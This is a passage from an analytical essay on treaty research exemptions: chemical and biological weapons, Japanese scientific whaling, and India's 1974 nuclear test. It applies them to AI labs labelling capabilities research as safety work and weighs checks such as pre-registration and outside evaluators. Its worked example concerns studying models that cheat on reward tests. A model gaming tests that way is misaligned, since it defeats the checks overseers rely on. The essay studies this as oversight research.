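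The United States makes similar accusations against Russia. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the US government had certified Russia as in breach of the treaty for using a nerve agent against a defector in Britain in 2018. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tougher action against Russia, the US government believes that Russia still has an undeclared programme, but member states have not opened a formal OPCW investigation. The treaty lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but none did so in 2024.

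An accusation against Iran bears more directly on the exemption. The United States (2025) told the OPCW's Executive Council that Iran was pursuing pharmaceutical-based agents for offensive purposes, citing leaked Iranian documents. Medicine and law enforcement are both permitted purposes, so a drug that knocks people out could be an anaesthetic, a police weapon or a military one, depending on who has it and how much they have. This ambiguity would exist even if the accusation had not come from an adversary.

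### Biological weapons: the same test without the machinery

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its first article bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means preventing disease, as vaccines do. The Chemical Weapons Convention later used nearly the same test of types and quantities.

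The biological treaty has no provisions that would let an outsider apply the test. It sets no maximum quantity, requires no list of facilities and has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries, formerly including the Soviet Union, have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s, it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that also did real pharmaceutical work. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments could not establish the cause because they had no right to inspect.

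Outsiders eventually learned about the programme largely from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, and their hosts described the work as defensive. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, left for the United States the same year. By then the programme had run for about 17 years after the treaty took effect.

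Inspection would have been harder for biological weapons than for chemical ones. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a tiny culture can become a large one in days, so a weight limit on stocks would do little to prevent weapons production. From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated over a system of declarations and visits. The talks collapsed when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence research and commercial secrets.

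According to the Arms Control Association, the State Department reported in 2005 that six countries had or were seeking biological weapons, and one of its officials told reporters that verifying compliance was a "real challenge". Twenty years later, the department said that North Korea had a dedicated national programme for offensive biological weapons, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025).

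The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspectorate, so an innocent country has as much trouble clearing its name as others have in convicting a guilty one. The Wikipedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* says that members have used the treaty's complaint procedure only once, in 2022, when Russia invoked a debunked theory about weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The Security Council declined to investigate. A standing inspectorate could have visited the laboratories and published what it found.

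### Whaling: permits a government gives itself

The whaling case is the best documented of the four because a court examined the research in detail. Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets each government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers the government "thinks fit". Killing whales under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the treaty, including any catch limits. The government must report its permits to the International Whaling Commission, whose Scientific Committee reviews each proposal beforehand and can comment on it but cannot refuse it.

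The Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research programme called JARPA in the Antarctic the following season. Japan first planned to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. It then dropped the sperm whales and cut the minke figure to 300, explaining that a longer study could get accurate results from smaller samples, but later raised the figure to about 400. JARPA killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years.

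JARPA II began in November 2005, a year before the Scientific Committee finished its review of the first programme. Its yearly targets were 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks, and it had no end date. A Japanese foundation held the permits and sold the meat to help pay for the research. Australia sued Japan over the programme in 2010.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice asked whether a whaling programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. The court held that whether a programme was "for purposes of" research could not depend simply on what the government issuing the permit believed.

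The judges left several things out of this test. Australia wanted them to define research by four criteria, including peer review and killing whales only where no other method would work. The judges refused and offered no definition of their own. They did not decide whether Japan's questions were important or whether its methods were the best available. They also set aside the private motives of officials, since a government can have several reasons for one policy. Selling the meat was lawful because the treaty allows it. But Japan could not kill more whales than the research needed in order to pay for the research, because the judges held that the research objectives "alone must be sufficient" to justify the programme.

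They then compared the programme with its own plan.

| What the judges examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Killing whales instead of using other methods | Not unreasonable in itself, but no sign that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer |
| Scale | A minke target about double that of JARPA's last years, although the two programmes were similar |
| How Japan chose the numbers | Little explanation, and fin and humpback samples too small to answer at least one central question |
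| Planned against actual catch | A gap suggesting that the targets were larger than reasonable |
| Duration | No end date |
| Scientific output | Minimal |
| Work with other research bodies | Limited |

Japan killed 853 minke whales in the first season of JARPA II but only 103 in the 2012–13 season. Over those eight seasons it killed about 3,600, roughly half of what it had planned, along with 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Protest ships caused part of the shortfall. But Japan told the judges the research was still useful with fewer whales, which made it harder to explain why it had needed 850 a year.

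Japan cited only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. They used data from a total of nine whales, and neither addressed the programme's stated objectives. The judges accepted that the main results might come later, but the first six-year phase had already ended.

The International Court of Justice decided by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's whaling programme JARPA II broadly involved scientific research but that its permits were not for purposes of scientific research. The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits and grant no more for that programme. It also found that Japan had met its procedural duty to submit the plan for review. A government can therefore complete all the paperwork for a research exemption and still abuse it. In this case, the paperwork made the abuse possible to prove, because it gave the judges published targets to compare with the catches.

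### What Japan did next

Soon after the judgment, Payne (2014) noted in *Australia v. Japan* that the ruling did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out future whaling that met the treaty's conditions. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. It then submitted a new plan to kill 333 minke whales a year for 12 years. Its ships returned in late 2015 and killed 333 whales in each of the next four seasons.

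The new programme answered several of the judges' criticisms. It had an end date and a target well below half the old one, and it killed whales of only one species. Many scientists and governments still doubted that the killing was necessary. But in October 2015 Japan had excluded disputes over living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, so Australia could not easily bring the same case again.

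In 2019 Japan left the Whaling Commission, resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and stopped hunting in the Antarctic. The judgment had already cut the Antarctic catch to less than half the old target, and Japan's departure from the treaty ended the hunt there. This outcome is hard to reconcile with the view that an exemption is the main constraint on a government that wants to carry out an activity. Payne notes that Norway and Iceland were also whaling at the time of the judgment, and the ban did not bind them because they had objected to it.

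### India's peaceful nuclear explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes. The agreements did not provide for inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which now inspects civilian nuclear sites, did not open until 1957.

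A reactor of this kind turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. India built a plant to extract the plutonium, and on 18 May 1974 it used plutonium from CIRUS in an underground explosion in the Rajasthan desert. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking any promise.

India's claim that its 1974 nuclear test was peaceful was less absurd then than it sounds now. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosions for digging and mining, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which India had refused to sign, promised to share the benefits of such explosions. But the device was the same whatever its purpose. In 1971, Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, that Canada would have to reconsider their cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied material for an explosive. Gandhi replied that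 there was no need to interpret the two countries' agreements in the light of a hypothetical case. Raja Ramanna, who had led the work on the device, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb.

Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The main exporting countries, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting in London in 1975 and published common rules in 1978. Buyers now had to promise not to use the exports for *any* nuclear explosive, which removed the argument about what counts as peaceful. They also had to accept inspections, and sellers agreed to be cautious about exporting the technology for extracting plutonium. A 1978 American law went further and generally required buyers to open all their peaceful nuclear sites to inspection, including those they had built themselves. The suppliers' group adopted a similar condition in 1992.

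None of this recovered the plutonium. CIRUS ran until 2010 without international inspection, and India tested weapons openly in 1998. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that India's earlier test had prompted.

### Which features go with abuse

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Whaling | Canadian reactor in India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantity cap** | 1 tonne per country, with lower limits for most sites | None | Set by the government in its own permit | None |
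| **Named sites** | Yes, except small laboratories | No | A hunting area, in a published plan | One reactor |
| **Who grants the permit** | The government approves its own facilities | No permit needed | The government | The suppliers, once, when they made the deal |
| **Outside inspection** | Regular visits and instruments | None | Scientific review, without a veto | None at the reactor |
| **Test of purpose** | Types and quantities must fit the purpose | The same, in nearly the same words | From 2014, design and scale must be reasonable for the stated aims | The word "peaceful" |
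| **Outcome** | No publicly known large diversion from declared Schedule 1 sites, but hidden programmes elsewhere | A secret Soviet programme for about 17 years under the treaty | More than 10,000 Antarctic minke whales killed before the judgment | A nuclear explosion |

The row on permits shows that governments approve their own chemical facilities as well as their own research whaling, so self-licensing alone does not explain the problem with the whaling exemption. A government that approves a nerve-agent laboratory cannot set its own limit or keep inspectors out, whereas Japan could choose how many whales to catch, and the other members of the Whaling Commission could only object.

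The wording of a purpose test seems to matter less than its drafters might hope. The chemical and biological weapons treaties both test purpose by types and quantities, but only the chemical treaty gives outsiders the declarations, limits and inspections they need to apply that test. In the whaling case, judges applied a vaguer phrase about scientific research quite strictly because they could compare a published plan with nine years of results.

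Exemptions also tend to be abused when the permitted research produces the banned thing in useful amounts. Research whaling yielded the same meat as commercial whaling, and a research reactor yielded enough plutonium for a bomb. Countries that planned to fight with chemical weapons stockpiled hundreds or thousands of tonnes, so the one-tonne cap keeps permitted work well below the scale of an arsenal. The cap cannot prevent a murder, as the attack in Britain showed.

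The countries also cheated in different ways. Japan and India acted openly and argued about the treaties' wording, so clearer definitions and a court could help. The Soviet Union and Syria hid their work, and defectors or a change of government did more to expose it than clearer definitions could have. Whether AI developers are more likely to stretch an exemption or to hide work it doesn't cover is a separate question.

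### How little four cases can prove

Of the four exemptions, only the chemical one has held up reasonably well, so any feature unique to it looks like the reason. It has a fixed cap and is the only one with regular inspections, but it also belongs to the newest of the agreements. Its drafters had seen the biological treaty's weaknesses, and many governments had by then lost interest in chemical weapons. A feature that appeared in just one of the four cases by chance would have a one in four chance of appearing in the successful one. Comparing the cases cannot separate the effect of the cap from that of the inspections, or the effect of either from the fact that most members didn't want the weapons.

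It is also uncertain how well these exemptions have worked. An exemption without inspectors may appear free of abuse because nobody can find the cheating, as the Soviet programme did to many people in the 1970s. Inspections give cheats a reason to move elsewhere, so a good record at declared sites may partly reflect cheating at undeclared ones. Syria hid whole facilities, and nobody knows how many other countries have done so successfully.

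These four cases are also famous, three of them because something went wrong. Thousands of laboratories work with dangerous germs every day under the "peaceful purposes" clause, apparently within its terms. Counting them would make the biological exemption look much better than it does in the table, if the measure is the number of users who comply. The Soviet case outweighs them all if the measure is the harm a single user can do. Which measure matters more depends on how much damage one abuse can cause.

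## When capabilities work is labelled as safety work

A developer could do capabilities research under a safety exemption without lying outright, because many experiments serve both purposes. Suppose a safety team wants to know when a model that is rewarded for solving programming problems starts to cheat. It needs ten finished training runs, five with loopholes in the tests and five without. But reinforcement learning is unstable, because the training program estimates which choices earned the reward from a limited number of attempts, and a few lucky ones can push the model so far that it starts writing nonsense. If four runs in ten collapse, the team has to start about 17 to finish ten. It asks its assistant to make the training more stable, the assistant cuts the failure rate to one in ten, and the team then needs to start only about 11.

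The people who train the flagship model would gain just as much. If a collapsed run costs as much as a finished one, the new recipe cuts the expected cost of each finished run by a third, whatever the run is for. An auditor reading the code or the training logs could not tell the two uses apart.

One precedent is proximal policy optimisation, a method for keeping reinforcement learning stable that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. It takes the ratio of the updated model's probability of making a certain choice to the old model's, and gives no further credit for moving that ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. OpenAI later used the method in the human-feedback training behind ChatGPT.

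### Aims, effects and sincere belief

The stability project would count as safety work under a rule that classifies research by its aim, since the team wants to understand cheating, but as capabilities work under a rule that classifies research by its effect, since the recipe makes training cheaper. Anthropic's 14-day commitment classifies research by its aim, because it bars research "aimed at" improving future models.

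A company's aims are hard to check, and it can sincerely hold a very broad one. Amodei argues that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by setting an example that competitors copy, and that this works better if Anthropic is in the lead. He also concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. By his argument, almost anything that keeps Anthropic in the lead serves safety in some way. Nobody at the company has claimed that the exemption covers all such work, but a test of sincerity alone wouldn't rule that out.

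Some of Anthropic's current work is on the boundary between safety and capabilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company is revising its reinforcement-learning environments and the data for its models' main training to improve alignment. These are also two of the main ingredients of a more capable model. For example, a model trained in a programming environment without loopholes learns to program as well as not to cheat.

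### Safety benchmarks that track capability

One way to avoid arguing about aims is to measure whether a safety result is just a by-product of general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety scores with general capabilities and training compute across dozens of chat models and safety benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities, so a company could raise its safety scores by building a more capable model and present the increase as progress on safety.

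A truthfulness test full of popular misconceptions rewards a model for knowing more facts, so work that makes models more capable can be labelled as safety work. If such a test had a correlation of 0.8 with general capability, capability would account for 64% of the variation in scores between models (0.8² = 0.64), leaving at most 36% for anything specific to honesty.

*Safetywashing* treats a high correlation between a benchmark and general capabilities as a warning, but a low one does not show that the benchmark is good, since a badly designed test may correlate with nothing. The correlation is also calculated across whole models, so it can't classify a single experiment as safety or capabilities work. A project could score well on a benchmark unrelated to capabilities and still produce a faster training method.

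The ten-failure study by Chen and colleagues, two years later, allows a more direct check because it measured the same models before and after each repair. The repairs reduced the bad behaviour, but instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, so greater general ability can't explain the gains. An exemption could require this before-and-after comparison, although it wouldn't show whether the method was useful elsewhere. For example, the stability recipe would pass, because a model that trains without collapsing need not score higher than one trained successfully after two failed attempts.

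### Who draws the line now

Under the 14-day commitment, Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that the exemption applies where the company has the most discretion, and quotes Amodei's own essay: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei wrote this to argue for a law. He presents the 14 days as an experiment and a first step, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

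Amodei made a similar concession in September about Anthropic's published safety reports, saying that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic and its critics therefore both want outsiders to check the company, but they disagree about whether it will support a law that makes this happen.

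Charlie Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, doubts that it will. According to Common Dreams (2026), he liked Amodei's essay but thinks people should judge Anthropic by its lobbying, and the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department seek a court order against a model, and only if it showed that over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion, were imminent. The draft would also have overridden state rules on third-party evaluation, which is the kind of check that a safety exemption needs. Within a few days of the first report on the draft, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state laws.

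Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which is a fair test. His evidence concerns how much oversight the company wants and includes no example of Anthropic mislabelling research. But such examples would be hard to find without a log that outsiders can read.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object more broadly that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably predict how dangerous a model may become. They fear "a sort of safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on as before with official approval. Their argument is about approving models, but it has some force for research labels too, because a reviewer who classifies the stability project by its effects has to predict what a training recipe will do for models that don't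 exist yet.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A promised safety budget means little when nobody can check it, as the best-known one in the industry shows. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years.

The team lasted about ten months. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune, cites unnamed people familiar with the team's work who said it never got the compute. Quartz's summary of his report says that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's budget never came close to 20%. OODA Loop relays a similar account from someone on the team, who said that even requests for a fraction of the promised compute often failed. In April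 2026, Tech Brew reported a New Yorker finding that the team had received around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

These accounts agree, but they rely on unnamed sources who may be the same few people, and OpenAI has published no figures that would confirm or refute them. Leike did say publicly, when he resigned in May 2024, that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities.

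The wording of the pledge also gave OpenAI a lot of flexibility. Many people took it to mean 20% of all the company's compute, but it covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised share would shrink as the company bought more chips. Even so, if OpenAI's total had tripled in ten months, the promised amount would still have been nearly 7% of it, several times what the New Yorker reported. OpenAI could have answered that it meant to use most of the compute in the later years, which would have been consistent with the pledge.

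In August 2024, after the team had gone, Sam Altman described the commitment more broadly, as 20% for safety efforts across the entire company. That could include work on product safeguards that OpenAI needed anyway. Tech Brew quotes his more recent assurance that the company would run safety projects "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

People found out about the shortfall because a team that wanted the compute didn't get it, and some of its members talked to reporters. If a company met a 20% target by relabelling product work as safety work, nobody would have an obvious reason to complain. Any required minimum for safety compute, like the one the AI Futures Project proposes, would be more exposed to relabelling than to a shortfall.

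### An international body that classifies research

MIRI's researchers would take the decision away from companies altogether. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, part of a draft treaty on the website of a book by two of them, defines five kinds of restricted research:

- better methods of creating frontier models, if they would improve capabilities or efficiency
- ways to train models across scattered or consumer hardware
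- AI approaches other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the treaty's international agency would class each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review. Nobody could carry out, fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. Researchers could ask the division where the boundary lay, and the division could move it as conditions changed.

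Because the definition depends on effects, the team's interest in cheating is irrelevant. If the stability recipe would work on frontier models, it makes AI development more efficient. The agency could still put the project in the controlled class and let it continue under supervision. The decision therefore moves from the company to the agency, where it is just as hard, but the person making it has no product to sell.

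The draft does not explain how to make that decision. A reader of the closely related treaty by Scher and colleagues asked about its article on restricted research. One of the authors replied that they had no good answers about the details and might spend a couple of months working on them. The reader had suggested some rough tests, which he described as bad ideas to prompt better ones. One would ban any system that still worked when other researchers copied it into a different domain. This is a clever test of generality, but it would ban the stability recipe, and it would have banned training on human feedback, which went from simulated robots to chatbots.

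Scher and colleagues are more definite about enforcement. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for governments to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

In the United States, classification would also face constitutional objections. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. A classification scheme would then be a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety, which is difficult to argue about a method that stops training runs from collapsing.

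The United States has classified research before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear information secret, and courts have rarely tested the law. In 1979 the government tried to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Mark and Scher explain that the government also rarely prosecutes leaks, because a trial might reveal more secrets.

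They distinguish training algorithms, which people write for other people to read and which the First Amendment probably protects, from weights, which it probably doesn't. They also expect that courts would more readily uphold a licensing system for powerful models than a ban on publishing research. An American exemption would therefore be easier to defend in court if the safety label determined whether an assistant could run a job rather than what a researcher could publish.

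### Testing five safeguards on one project

Suppose three teams ask for an exemption with the same one-line description: "making reinforcement learning more stable, in order to study reward hacking".

| | Careful team | Opportunistic team | Dishonest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs spent on stability | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Runs that measure cheating | 160 | 40 | None |
| Where the recipe goes | Stays in the safety team's code | To the flagship team | To the flagship team |

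The opportunistic team is the most realistic of the three and the hardest to deal with. The team does study cheating, and everything in its request is true.

**Outside classification** would have an independent evaluator decide whether the project qualified as safety work. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* already calls for a law requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, though to assess risk, not to label research. An evaluator with access to the job log would soon catch the dishonest team, since none of its runs measures cheating. But all three requests look alike when they arrive, so classifying them only once, at the start, would achieve little.

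Evaluators would also make mistakes. Suppose that five of every 100 requests are false, and that an evaluator catches 80% of those but wrongly refuses 10% of the honest ones. The evaluator would then refuse four false requests and nine or ten honest ones. This could burden honest researchers more than any of the other four safeguards, so an evaluator's doubts should lead to a closer look instead of an automatic refusal.

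**Pre-registered aims.** Before starting, each team would file its question, measurements, number of runs and the point at which it would stop working on stability. The careful team might promise to stop tuning once nine runs in ten finished, or after 40 attempts. An auditor could then compare the filing with the log. The judges in the whaling case made similar use of Japan's published catch targets when they asked whether the programme's scale was reasonable for its stated aims.

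By a rough count, the stable recipe saves between five and six runs in each ten-run experiment, so about seven experiments save as many runs as the 40 used for tuning. The careful team's 160 measurement runs are enough for 14 experiments. The opportunistic team would need about 65 experiments to justify its 360 tuning runs, and it has planned fewer than four. This slightly overstates the case against the opportunistic team, because a larger model may need stability before anyone can study it, but the team would then have to explain why its model does.

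A developer that wanted to cheat could file inflated numbers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly worries that a company could game mandatory risk reports. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California law and keeping another that it takes more seriously. Inflated filings would at least leave a written record that an evaluator could compare across projects.

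The filing might take honest researchers half a day. A larger problem is that good safety research often starts with an unexpected result, which a strict plan would stop a team from pursuing. Dated amendments to the plan solve most of this if someone reads them.

If every exempted project had to publish its measurements within, say, six months, the dishonest team would have nothing to publish. The opportunistic team could still publish a respectable paper on cheating from 40 of its runs without mentioning the other 360, unless the rule also required a count of all runs.

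Amodei wants competitors to adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, but they would adopt the stability recipe for its savings. Publishing the recipe could also conflict with MIRI's scheme, which forbids anyone to publish banned research. As a workable compromise, teams could publish what they learned about cheating and show the recipe only to the evaluator. Honest researchers would lose a few weeks to writing. They would also need assurance that a paper finding no effect counts as a result, or they would feel pressure to find an effect.

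The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends separating the people who assess a model's capabilities from those who develop it, to make the assessments more objective. Applied to research, this would bar anyone on an exempted project from also training products. The opportunistic team's handover would then be harder and more visible, because the recipe would have to pass between departments instead of staying with one person.

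But the people who best understand unstable training are usually those who train the products. Anthropic has recently moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News. This is a real commitment to safety work, and it also fills the safety teams with people who know what would help the next flagship model. A rule could bar them from returning to product training for six months after an exempted project ends, but some of the best engineers would then refuse to join, and a small developer might not have enough people for two teams. Separation would also do little to stop a dishonest team, which could work entirely within the safety department and send its training recipe to the product team in a document.

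A penalty deters cheating only if its size times the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose a flagship reinforcement-learning run costs $30 million and the recipe cuts the share of runs that collapse from four in ten to one in ten. The average cost of a finished run then falls from $50 million to about $33 million, a saving of about $17 million. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, a fine would have to exceed about $83 million to make a single use unprofitable. A developer that can restart a collapsed run from a saved copy would save less per run, but it would also use the recipe many times.

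Taking away the exemption might work better than a fine because the loss grows with the exemption's value. But the loss would fall mostly on safety researchers, including those who had done nothing wrong, and would give their colleagues a reason to keep quiet about a false label.

Honest researchers have more reason to care about what triggers the penalty than about its size. If a team could be punished whenever an evaluator later decided that its project had helped capabilities too much, sensible people would avoid reinforcement learning, including work on reward hacking, which is among the problems that most need their attention. If the penalty were instead for false statements, such as leaving 360 runs out of a filing, the careful team would have little to fear. The opportunistic team could escape punishment by describing its plans accurately, but the evaluator would then see a request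 for 360 tuning runs and 40 measurements and could turn it down.
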